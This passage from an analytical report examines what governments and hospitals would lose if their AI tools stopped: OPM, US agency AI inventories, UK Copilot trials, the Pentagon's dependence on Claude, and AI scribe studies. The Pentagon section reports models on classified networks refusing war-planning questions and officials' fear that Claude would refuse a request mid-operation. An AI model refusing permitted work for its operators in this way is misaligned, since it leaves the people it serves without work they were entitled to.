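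Some of OPM's work with AI would be hard to stop halfway through. One employee was using it to sort thousands of pages of training material as the agency merged 119 human resources systems into one. Others had used it to rewrite the software that retirement contact centres use to track customers. That software might keep running without the AI, but its maintainers would lose the tool that helped write it.

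OPM staff could choose among ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Starr wanted to keep several so that people could move to whichever was best and suppliers would have to compete. Having several tools also leaves OPM well prepared to lose any one of them.

OPM's senior officials liked its AI tools far more than its staff did overall. In June, the agency asked employees whether they would recommend the tools and scored the answers from -100 to 100. The overall score was 17.9, while the director's office scored 95.7. If someone proposed removing the tools, their strongest supporters would be the people best placed to defend them.

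### What agencies use AI for

Most federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Brookings counts 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, a fivefold rise.

Estimates of how much the number of AI uses agencies reported grew in 2025 range from 69% at Brookings to 105% in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Government Executive starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, while the Brookings percentage implies about 2,130. Some of the increase in both estimates comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and told FedScoop this was mainly because it had started to report more of its research. Without NASA, the Brookings total would have risen by about half.

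The lists include much more than chatbots. More than half of the Justice Department's entries support law enforcement, and 45% of those from Veterans Affairs involve health and medical services. The much smaller Social Security Administration has 17 entries for delivering services and processing benefits. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 entries and Claude in 25, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services.

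Those numbers understate the use of Copilot and Claude. The Treasury did not mention Claude in its list, yet about 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code. Veterans Affairs used Claude in its cybersecurity centre through a product from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon. An agency that looked only for contracts with Anthropic could miss a tool like that until it stopped working.

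Among the listed uses for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet started, so most were not yet part of daily operations. Agencies had already retired about 9% of all listed uses, which shows that they do give up AI tools in the ordinary course of business, though presumably these are usually tools that nobody would miss.

Contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in full operation, compared with about half of those still in preparation, according to Brookings. Agencies would often need the contractor's help to replace the model inside such a system, and few have the staff to do it alone. The government posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the Brookings study in April 2026.

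Agencies rated 445 of the uses, about 12%, as high-impact, meaning that the AI is the main basis for significant decisions or affects people's rights or safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to list each of these uses individually. Veterans Affairs had 215, nearly half of the high-impact uses, including systems that summarise clinical data and answer calls from veterans.

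The high-impact rating reflects how much harm a system's wrong answer could do, not whether staff could manage without the system. A system that flags possible threats may be rated high-impact even if investigators could go back to reading the files themselves. An office might be unable to manage without a routine tool if it has cut the staff who used to do that work.

The count of 445 may also be too low. Agencies identified another 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but decided they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, called that test extremely narrow.

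Agencies faced an April 2026 deadline to bring certain high-impact systems up to minimum safety standards or stop using them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their lists around that time, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Some of those changes may have been honest corrections, but the deadline gave agencies an incentive to reclassify systems they wanted to keep. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation still lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

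### Britain measures what an AI assistant saves

The British government has also made agreements with AI companies, including memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. In early 2026 its AI Engineering Lab began offering public-sector software teams licences of up to six months for Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Amazon's coding tools, according to CDDO's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026). Like the American deals, the licences let officials try several suppliers cheaply.

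For general office work, several large departments have tried or bought Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside Word, Outlook and Teams. Its list price was £277.20 per user per year on top of the usual subscription. Verdict estimated that covering the whole civil service at that price would cost about £140 million a year, though the government could probably have negotiated a discount.

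The tax authority, HMRC, began with 32,000 Copilot licences in October 2025 and planned to have 50,000 in 2026 (Horton 2025, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*). Staff had to take a 90-minute course first. In April 2026, HMRC was rolling out 29,000 licences and preparing to activate AI agents (Horton 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*).

Three government trials that began in autumn 2024 tried to measure what officials gained from Copilot. Their results are some of the best evidence of what an office would lose if it had to give up an AI assistant.

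The largest trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 20,000 people in 12 organisations for three months. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). That figure comes from 7,115 survey replies, in which people picked a range such as "more than an hour" and the researchers averaged the ranges. The trial had no comparison group, and people are not very good at estimating how much time they have saved.

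For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries, and its evaluators subtracted time for drafts that nobody used and for tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. Drafting a document with Copilot saved 1.3 hours on average and summarising a meeting saved 0.7 hours, but scheduling took 0.6 hours longer.

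The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports better and in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and made more mistakes. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this.

The business department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either. The time savings themselves were similar to those in the larger trial. Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of times that task appears in the diaries gives about two hours a week for each person who kept one, or 24 minutes a day. The department was more sceptical because it asked what people did with the time. Some spent it on more valuable work, and others went to training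 sessions or took a walk at lunch. The department had collected little data on productivity, so it remains unclear whether Copilot improved it.

Licence holders also used Copilot fairly lightly. They averaged 1.14 actions per working day, and only about 30% used it on a typical working day.

The most careful estimate comes from the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, published in January 2026. The department surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 similar employees without it, then adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group makes this more credible than the 26-minute estimate, but the true saving could well be smaller, because the figures still came from the employees themselves and many users had volunteered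 or been nominated by colleagues.

Together, the trials suggest that an official without Copilot would lose roughly 4% to 6% of a working day. Saving that much time is worthwhile across a large department, but Copilot is still much closer to the invented chatbot in the first section than to the claims tool. Senior officials and managers also tend to use AI for small jobs. In a survey of more than 2,000 civil service managers by their union, nearly two thirds had used AI, but nine in ten of those users had used it only for basic administration, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*.

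People were more attached to Copilot than those savings might suggest. In the 20,000-person trial, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without it, though only 63% thought losing it would make them less productive. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 77% were extremely interested in keeping their licences, while only 50% had been extremely interested in getting one. A department that withdrew Copilot should therefore expect complaints even from people whose output would hardly change.

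The public would have noticed very little. During the trial, the Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot only to staff in its central offices, not to those who dealt with claimants in Jobcentres. In April 2025 the department gave all its staff a free version that could draft text and answer questions but had no access to the department's own data, so anyone who lost the paid version could still use the free one.

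## The Pentagon comes to depend on one model, late 2024 to February 2026

Civilian officials could often choose among several companies' models, but for more than a year Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model in regular use on the US military's classified networks, which carry intelligence and war plans. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors, but in February 2026 it still used their models only for unclassified work.

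### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Classified networks aren't connected to the internet, so a contractor has to run a copy of the model inside them. That takes security approval, an approved cloud, a company to connect the model to the military's data (an integrator), and staff who make the model part of their work.

The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, as Vincent explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, one step below top secret, according to OODA Loop. An AI company that supports classified projects also needs a security clearance. Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District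 of California in the company's later lawsuit against the government.

Anthropic at first relied on its partners' accreditation, as it had with civilian agencies. In November 2024 Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for many defence agencies, announced that those agencies could use Claude inside its AI Platform on Amazon's cloud. Palantir and Amazon already held level 6 accreditation.

The integrator's software controls what the model can see. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026), German gives the example of an analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library of documents the analyst is cleared to read and passes the relevant ones to the model, which writes the answer. Such systems often delete the exchange when the session ends. The documents stay in the library, so an agency that removes the model keeps its data.

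| Layer | How Claude got through it | What a replacement model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security approval | Partners' accreditation, then Anthropic's own clearance | Its own security reviews |
| Cloud | Amazon's classified servers | Space on an approved cloud that can run it |
| Integrator | Palantir's AI Platform | A connection to the same platform |
| Workflow | Staff built tools and habits around it | New tests, new instructions and retraining |

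Estimates of how long a replacement would take differ partly because some cover only the model and others cover a whole system. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself is simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), people familiar with the dispute estimated that it would take three months or more to get a comparably powerful tool on classified networks, and that replacing the whole capability could take a year or longer.

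According to Defense One, the Pentagon was still asking military commands in February 2026 how much they used Anthropic's products. It would therefore have had difficulty estimating how much work rebuilding its workflows would take.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the military's early software for spotting vehicles and people in drone video worked, but that staff could not fit it into a process built on whiteboards, PowerPoint and email (Pirate Wires). The military had to reorganise the work before the software was of much use. Staff could keep the reorganised process if Claude were replaced, but they would have to learn where the new model makes mistakes.

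### Why Claude had no real competitor

Claude was the only frontier model available in the military's classified systems, though Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) and other reports call it simply the only model. Scale AI, a data company, announced in May 2023 that it was putting a language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps (Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*). By November 2024, some military users also had Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale had adapted for combat planning and intelligence, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024).

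OpenAI's models were also approved to run on Microsoft's secret and top-secret government clouds from early 2025, and Microsoft named Palantir as an early adopter (Phillips, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, 2025). Yet a year later, Axios still listed ChatGPT among the models available only in unclassified systems, so the approval evidently had not given many people access to OpenAI's models on classified ones.

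Claude's main advantage was that it ran on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud computing for military operations. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the easiest model to deploy there. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft's, and xAI, the maker of Grok, worked with Oracle. Moving a model from one company's cloud to another's could undo months of work.

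From March 2025 Anthropic also supplied Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work that can analyse top-secret documents and has fewer restrictions than the public one. Defence staff came to favour it because it was easy to use, as Tiron reports in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

None of these advantages was permanent. Given time, a competitor could get a model approved, adapt it to another cloud and connect it to Palantir's software. But no competitor had finished this work by the time the Pentagon wanted an alternative.

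### Four contracts and a chatbot for everyone

The Pentagon had begun to widen its choice of AI suppliers in the summer of 2025. On July 14, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). The companies were to develop AI agents for military, intelligence and office work. The contract ceilings do not show how much the Pentagon spent or how widely the agents were used.

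Most staff first encountered a frontier model at work through GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal that the department opened on December 9, 2025. Google's Gemini was its first model, available to 3 million civilian and military personnel (Google Cloud, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all of them to log in and start using it immediately.

By April 2026 more than a million people, about a third of those eligible, had signed on, according to German. That is very fast for four months. But the figure counts anyone who logged in even once, after an instruction from the head of the department, so it measures access better than reliance.

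Staff could use GenAI.mil to draft documents, do research and analyse files. The War Department (2025) also offered free training and connected Gemini to Google Search to make its answers more reliable. From March 2026 staff could build their own AI agents for unclassified work (Kelly, *Gemini for Government*, 2026). They could not use classified material on the portal or connect the portal to secure databases. Losing GenAI.mil would probably have affected most of them much as losing Copilot would affect a British official.

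Gemini was the portal's only model until August 31, 2026, when the department added ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent reports that the department had also planned to add Claude, but that its dispute with Anthropic disrupted the plan. For almost nine months, the Pentagon's largest AI service also depended on one company. The risk was smaller because staff could use other approved models through commercial services such as Ask Sage, to which 14,000 teams across 27 government agencies subscribed.

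### What Claude did inside Maven

Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and supporting targeting. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and a user can compare the available aircraft or missiles, order a strike and watch the result, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

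Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

Language models let those users ask questions in ordinary English. In one Palantir demonstration, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst then asks a chatbot about it (NDTV). In another, the assistant proposes courses of action. Maven users can also ask questions about documents they upload, set up their own assistants and build small functions without writing code. Each of those assistants and functions would need retesting if the model changed.

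Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military's Claude was closer to a chatbot than to an agent that acts on its own. Kahn said it sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to weapons.

Press accounts of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, make the AI's role sound much larger. The Decoder summarises a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also cites the Guardian, which reported that Palantir's system recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes.

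These accounts can both be right, because a chatbot that cannot fire a missile can still influence which targets a commander considers. The press reports describe Maven as a whole, and it is unclear which of its parts produced the rankings. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven, whose tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than language models. In this account, Claude helped coordinate other software but did not recommend targets directly.

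After a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. Defense One reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. The outdated data explains why the school was listed as a target, but does not show whether Claude handled the record at any stage.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting unit from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The military could therefore be very short of trained staff if it lost Maven altogether. Losing only Claude would do much less damage, because the corps achieved that result before Palantir added Claude to Maven.

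An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of the programme, said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS takes the figure from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. No public measurement confirms it. If the official is right, Maven without a language model would be about a fifth as fast as with one, but still about ten times as fast as the older methods.

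### Pentagon leaders realise how dependent they are

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traces the alarm to the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. He says an Anthropic executive asked Palantir after the raid whether the military had used Claude in it. Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next operation, and he took the problem to Hegseth. He called it a "whoa moment" for leaders, who realized they had no alternative supplier, as Ma reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (2026).

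Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software if it disliked the military's use of it. Anthropic denied this and told Axios that it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). In a later court declaration, Michael described a comment by an unnamed executive but identified no attempt to stop any operation.

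Anthropic probably could not have switched Claude off during a mission. The company testified that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on a contractor's classified system. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael did not dispute this, and the government's lawyer knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change the model without the department's consent. The department was still auditing to check.

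A refusal is a more plausible danger, because it comes from the model's training and needs no action by the supplier. Before Scale AI built Defense Llama, its staff had found that language models on classified networks refused to answer some questions about war planning. A Scale executive told DefenseScoop that a model might tell an officer in an exercise to seek a diplomatic solution. Anthropic had loosened Claude Gov's safeguards, but the Pentagon still had no second frontier model to use if Claude refused.

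Updates are another weak point. Pirate Wires reports that an update crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that this increased officials' fears about who controls the technology. A supplier can also decline to renew a contract or provide newer versions. That would leave the military with an ageing model but give commanders much more warning than a sudden shutdown.

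Michael's remedy was to bring in OpenAI, xAI and Google on the same terms as Anthropic. He said he wanted all of them because he needed redundancy.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for months without apparent objection until Michael took over its AI work in August 2025 and found what he described as 25 pages of prohibitions. He told Pirate Wires that they ruled out planning missile strikes. But he later wrote in an internal memo that the existing terms clearly permitted the military's use of Claude in its warfighting systems.

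That autumn the two sides began negotiating over adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department wanted the right to use every version of Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic eventually agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services.

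The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the military operates within the law. Its officials said that the two exceptions were vaguely defined, and that a department of 3 million people could not negotiate each case in advance. Michael gave the example of a hypersonic missile attack that left 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a person to choose a defence. He said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon phone to ask for an exemption. Anthropic called his account "patently false", but Michael repeated in a court declaration that its leaders had proposed real-time approval.

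Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI is too unreliable to control weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law does not account for what AI can do (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The company also denied wanting any say over missions and said it had proposed contract language stating that it had no such role.

The disagreement over surveillance was largely about practices that were already legal. Michael said that the Pentagon had no interest in spying on Americans. But government agencies can legally buy data about them, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles, so a promise to obey the law would not have settled Anthropic's objection. In the last days of the talks, Michael pressed for permission to analyse commercial data, including people's locations and browsing histories, according to a New York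 Times report cited by The Decoder.

The two sides were closer on weapons. Michael said Anthropic accepted that some missile defences must act faster than people can. They still disagreed about who should judge when Claude was reliable enough, and Anthropic would not leave that decision to the Pentagon.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That designation is a legal finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it bars the supplier's products from covered government work. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential.

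Officials knew that carrying out the first threat would hurt the military too. In Axios's *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, one said that Claude would be an "enormous pain" to disentangle, and another said that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Amodei had offered to help with an orderly handover if the talks failed. The talks failed, and on February 27 President Trump issued the order to stop using Claude.

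## What hospitals would lose if their AI stopped: trials and outages, 2024 to 2026

Hospitals have a better idea of what they would lose in a switch-off than the Pentagon did, because researchers have compared clinicians with and without AI scribes. The measured benefit is a rough estimate of the loss. If a scribe saves a doctor 16 minutes of writing a day, withdrawing it should add about 16 minutes to that doctor's day.

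The actual loss could be larger if the hospital no longer has human note-takers, or smaller if clinicians write better notes on their own after reading a few thousand AI drafts.

### Time savings at five academic health systems

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. Between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of them received access to an AI scribe, and the rest did not. All five systems used Epic, which logs the time each clinician spends on each task in the electronic record.

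The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed instead of where they ended up. Before they got the scribe, adopters spent an average of 2.68 hours on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Afterwards they spent 2.57 hours, about seven minutes less. Meanwhile the other clinicians went from 2.55 hours to 2.66, about seven minutes more. If the adopters' time would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the scribe saved them about 13 minutes. After adjusting for differences between individual clinicians, the month and the number of visits, the researchers estimated a saving of 16.0 minutes.

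Total time in the health record fell less, by 13.4 minutes. Clinicians apparently spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, such as checking drafts or answering patients' messages. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

These are small changes. Clinicians in the study spent about seven hours in the electronic health record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and the AI scribe cut their record time by 3%. A clinic that lost the scribe would run a little slower but stay open.

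Some clinicians would lose much more than the average. Those who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes on documentation and saw about one more patient a week. Primary care clinicians saved nearly as much time, while surgeons saved only 7 minutes. The averages are low partly because the study counted everyone who had access, including people who never opened the tool, and only 32% of adopters used it in at least half their visits. At the Cleveland Clinic, where established users used the scribe in 70% of eligible visits, each clinician would probably lose more if it were switched off.

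At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to use the scribe. Adopters already saw slightly more patients than non-adopters (28.2 a week against 26.3) and spent longer on their notes. People who expect to benefit from a tool tend to volunteer for it, so the study probably overstates how much a scribe would help a clinician who did not want one. This matters less for a switch-off, because most of the people who would lose the scribe chose it.

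Something else may also have changed when clinicians signed up. A doctor who had resolved to catch up on paperwork might have become faster anyway, and no statistical adjustment can rule that out. The study's most reliable estimates also cover only the first five months after adoption. Clinicians who have used a scribe for two years may lose more if it stops, or may have grown tired of correcting it.

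### Two randomised trials

Random assignment deals with most of this, because who gets the scribe is left to chance. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to three groups. From November 2024 to January 2025, one group had Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, another had one made by the company Nabla, and the third worked as usual.

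Nabla users cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with physicians who had no scribe. DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, too little to distinguish from no effect. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the trial measured the effect of offering a scribe, which is smaller than the effect of using one consistently.

Both groups reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, even though the DAX users had saved almost no time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing one, even if both take equally long. Physicians also knew whether they had a scribe, and people who are pleased with a new tool may rate their whole working life more favorably. According to the trial's conclusion, the burnout results need confirmation in larger studies.

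When physicians rated how often they found clinically significant inaccuracies in the scribes' notes, their answers averaged close to "occasionally" for both products. The trial recorded one mild adverse event. A hospital that stopped using its scribe would avoid these errors, but tired people typing notes from memory also make mistakes.

The University of Wisconsin ran a smaller trial among more committed users. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to receive Abridge's scribe at the start, in week 7 or in week 13. This let the researchers compare clinicians who already had the scribe with those still waiting, as well as each clinician's weeks with and without it.

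Burnout fell by about 20%, according to the trial summary in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. Clinicians spent 21 fewer minutes a day writing notes, and that result barely changed when the researchers left out the most extreme values.

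The effect on evening and weekend work was less robust. This work first appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but when Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the fall shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The five-system study did not find a clear change either. Scribes may well help some people get home earlier, but withdrawing them would not necessarily add half an hour of evening work for everyone.

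Wisconsin's volunteers had to be willing to use the scribe, own an Apple phone and see at least 20 patients a week. The median clinician used it for 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA. This heavier use may explain why the Wisconsin results look better. The university's hospital system, UW Health, has since given the scribe to 556 clinicians, who use it for 64.2% of the notes it can handle.

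After the trial, the researchers interviewed ten participants. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital removed the software. Ten is a small group, and most people who say they would consider leaving stay. Still, this is a stronger attachment than one would expect from 20 minutes a day, and it matches the survey of users at Vanderbilt.

These trials do not settle how large the benefit is. A systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence that scribes save documentation time as low-certainty. In its pooled analysis of the burnout studies, the range of results a new hospital might expect includes no improvement. Most of the studies also cover just two products, DAX Copilot and Abridge.

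### Whether scribes raise hospital bills

A hospital that switched off its AI scribe might also earn less, because a fuller note can justify billing a visit at a higher level on insurers' five-level scale. Charles Frazier, a senior executive at Riverside Health in Virginia, gives the example of a doctor who discusses a patient's lung disease but forgets to write it down, and so cannot bill for it (Healthcare Brew, *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*).

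Riverside began using Abridge in May 2024. Since then, the share of returning patients' visits that it bills at level four has risen 4 percentage points, and the share at level five has risen 1 point. McLeod Health saw a very similar rise at level four in its pilot. Frazier says the extra income more than covers Riverside's payments to Abridge, though he would not disclose the amount.

Neither hospital had a comparison group, and billing levels were already rising. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examines six large health systems that adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, or one to two points a year. Much of that period came before scribes were common, and new rules in 2021 changed how clinicians choose a billing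 level, so some of Riverside's increase would probably have happened without Abridge.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), comparing the 698 who adopted a scribe with the rest. Adopters saw 0.80 more patients a week than expected from the comparison group, and billed slightly more for each visit. At Medicare's rates, this was worth $3,044 per physician a year. The five-system study, which included UCSF, found a smaller gain of $167 per clinician a month, or about $2,000 a year.

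Insurers and hospitals now openly dispute these payments. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of insurers, says in a brief that AI-assisted coding is a driver of spending on hospital stays (Gale, 2026, *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*). The American Hospital Association calls such claims unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), arguing that patients are sicker and that the severity of hospital cases rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. That figure covers people admitted to hospital, so it cannot explain why routine office visits have moved up the scale.

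Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a research group, says the two sides agree on more in private. She told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and hospitals had all accepted that scribes increase billing levels. But she also told Axios that nobody yet has good data for 2025, when scribes spread fastest. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use national Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes, which should help fill that gap.

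Whether the higher bills are more accurate is still in dispute. At Wisconsin, professional coders checked 6,110 notes and found that the diagnosis codes matched the documentation better when clinicians had used the scribe (6.87 out of 10 against 5.94). This supports the hospitals' case, although an accurate diagnosis code does not prove that a visit deserved level four. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) notes that some scribes do not keep the recording or transcript. Without those, an auditor cannot check the note against what the doctor and patient said.

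A hospital loses money if it switches off its AI scribe, whether the scribe has been recording work that doctors really did or exaggerating it. If the records are accurate, the hospital goes unpaid for some of that work. If they are exaggerated, insurers and patients save money. Insurers would then have a reason to welcome the switch-off, and hospitals that defend the scribe politically could face organised opposition.

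Insurers have also begun to take back the extra revenue. Digital Health Insights reports that on October 1, 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many higher-level visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. According to Advisory Board, such programmes cut the payment by an average of about $50 a visit. At that rate, four downgraded visits a month would cancel out the extra $167 that the average clinician with a scribe brings in. Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in rejected claims at UCSF, but their data end in April 2025, before Cigna's change.

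Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, call this a coding arms race. If it continues, hospitals will keep paying for scribes while earning less from them. They would then lose less revenue by switching scribes off, but if only one hospital did so, insurers might treat its plainer notes just as strictly.

### The cost for 1,000 clinicians

The table shows what a health system would lose by withdrawing a scribe from 1,000 clinicians if the loss equaled the average gain in the five-system study. The calculation also has each clinician seeing patients for three eight-hour days a week, which is a round number and not a finding.

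| If 1,000 clinicians lost their scribe | Central estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time in the health record | 670 hours a week | 455 to 885 hours |
| Fewer patient visits | 490 a week | 170 to 810 |
| Lost revenue from visits | $2.0 million a year | $1.0 million to $3.0 million |

The 670 hours equal the working week of about 17 full-time staff. But the health system could not replace those hours by hiring 17 doctors, because they are spread across a thousand people at 13 minutes a day each. In this respect, the scribe is more like the office chatbot in the first section than the claims tool.

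The hospital would also stop paying for the scribe. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI gains ground but affordability lags* cites a Wall Street Journal report that licences usually cost $200 to $600 per physician a month, or $2.4 million to $7.2 million a year for 1,000 clinicians. On these figures, the health system would save a net $0.4 million to $5.2 million a year without the scribe.

That result depends heavily on the revenue figure, which Rotenstein and colleagues regard as a lower bound. They used Medicare's rates and counted only payments for office visits. With UCSF's estimate of $3,044 per physician, the loss would be $3.0 million, and a scribe at the lowest price would pay for itself. Revenue could also be higher for patients who stay in hospital, whose bills are much larger and for whom scribes are newer.

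Bringing back human scribes could change the estimate more than anything else. As UW Health's AI scribe spread, the number of its clinicians who used remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and its costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. If 200 of the 1,000 clinicians in the example went back to human scribes at that price, the hospital would pay about $4 million. It would also have to find the scribes, whose employers may have moved on to other work.

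A sudden failure has different effects from a planned withdrawal. If the scribe stopped for two weeks, the hospital would probably still owe the licence fee, and it would lose up to $77,000 in visit revenue. The revenue loss may be smaller, because patients already have appointments and most clinicians would see everyone on the list and finish their notes later. Much of the burden would then be extra evening work for clinicians, which would not appear in the hospital's accounts.

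### AI that takes over a specialist's work

Some medical AI saves far more labour than an AI scribe. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, specialised image-analysis software, rather than a frontier model, marked suspicious areas and helped decide which scans needed two readers and which needed one. In interim results, it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

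Radiologists using AI did 56 readings for every 100 under the old method, a 44% reduction. If they went back to the old method, they would have to do about 79% more readings than they do with AI. A clinician who lost an AI scribe would spend about 3% more time in the health record.

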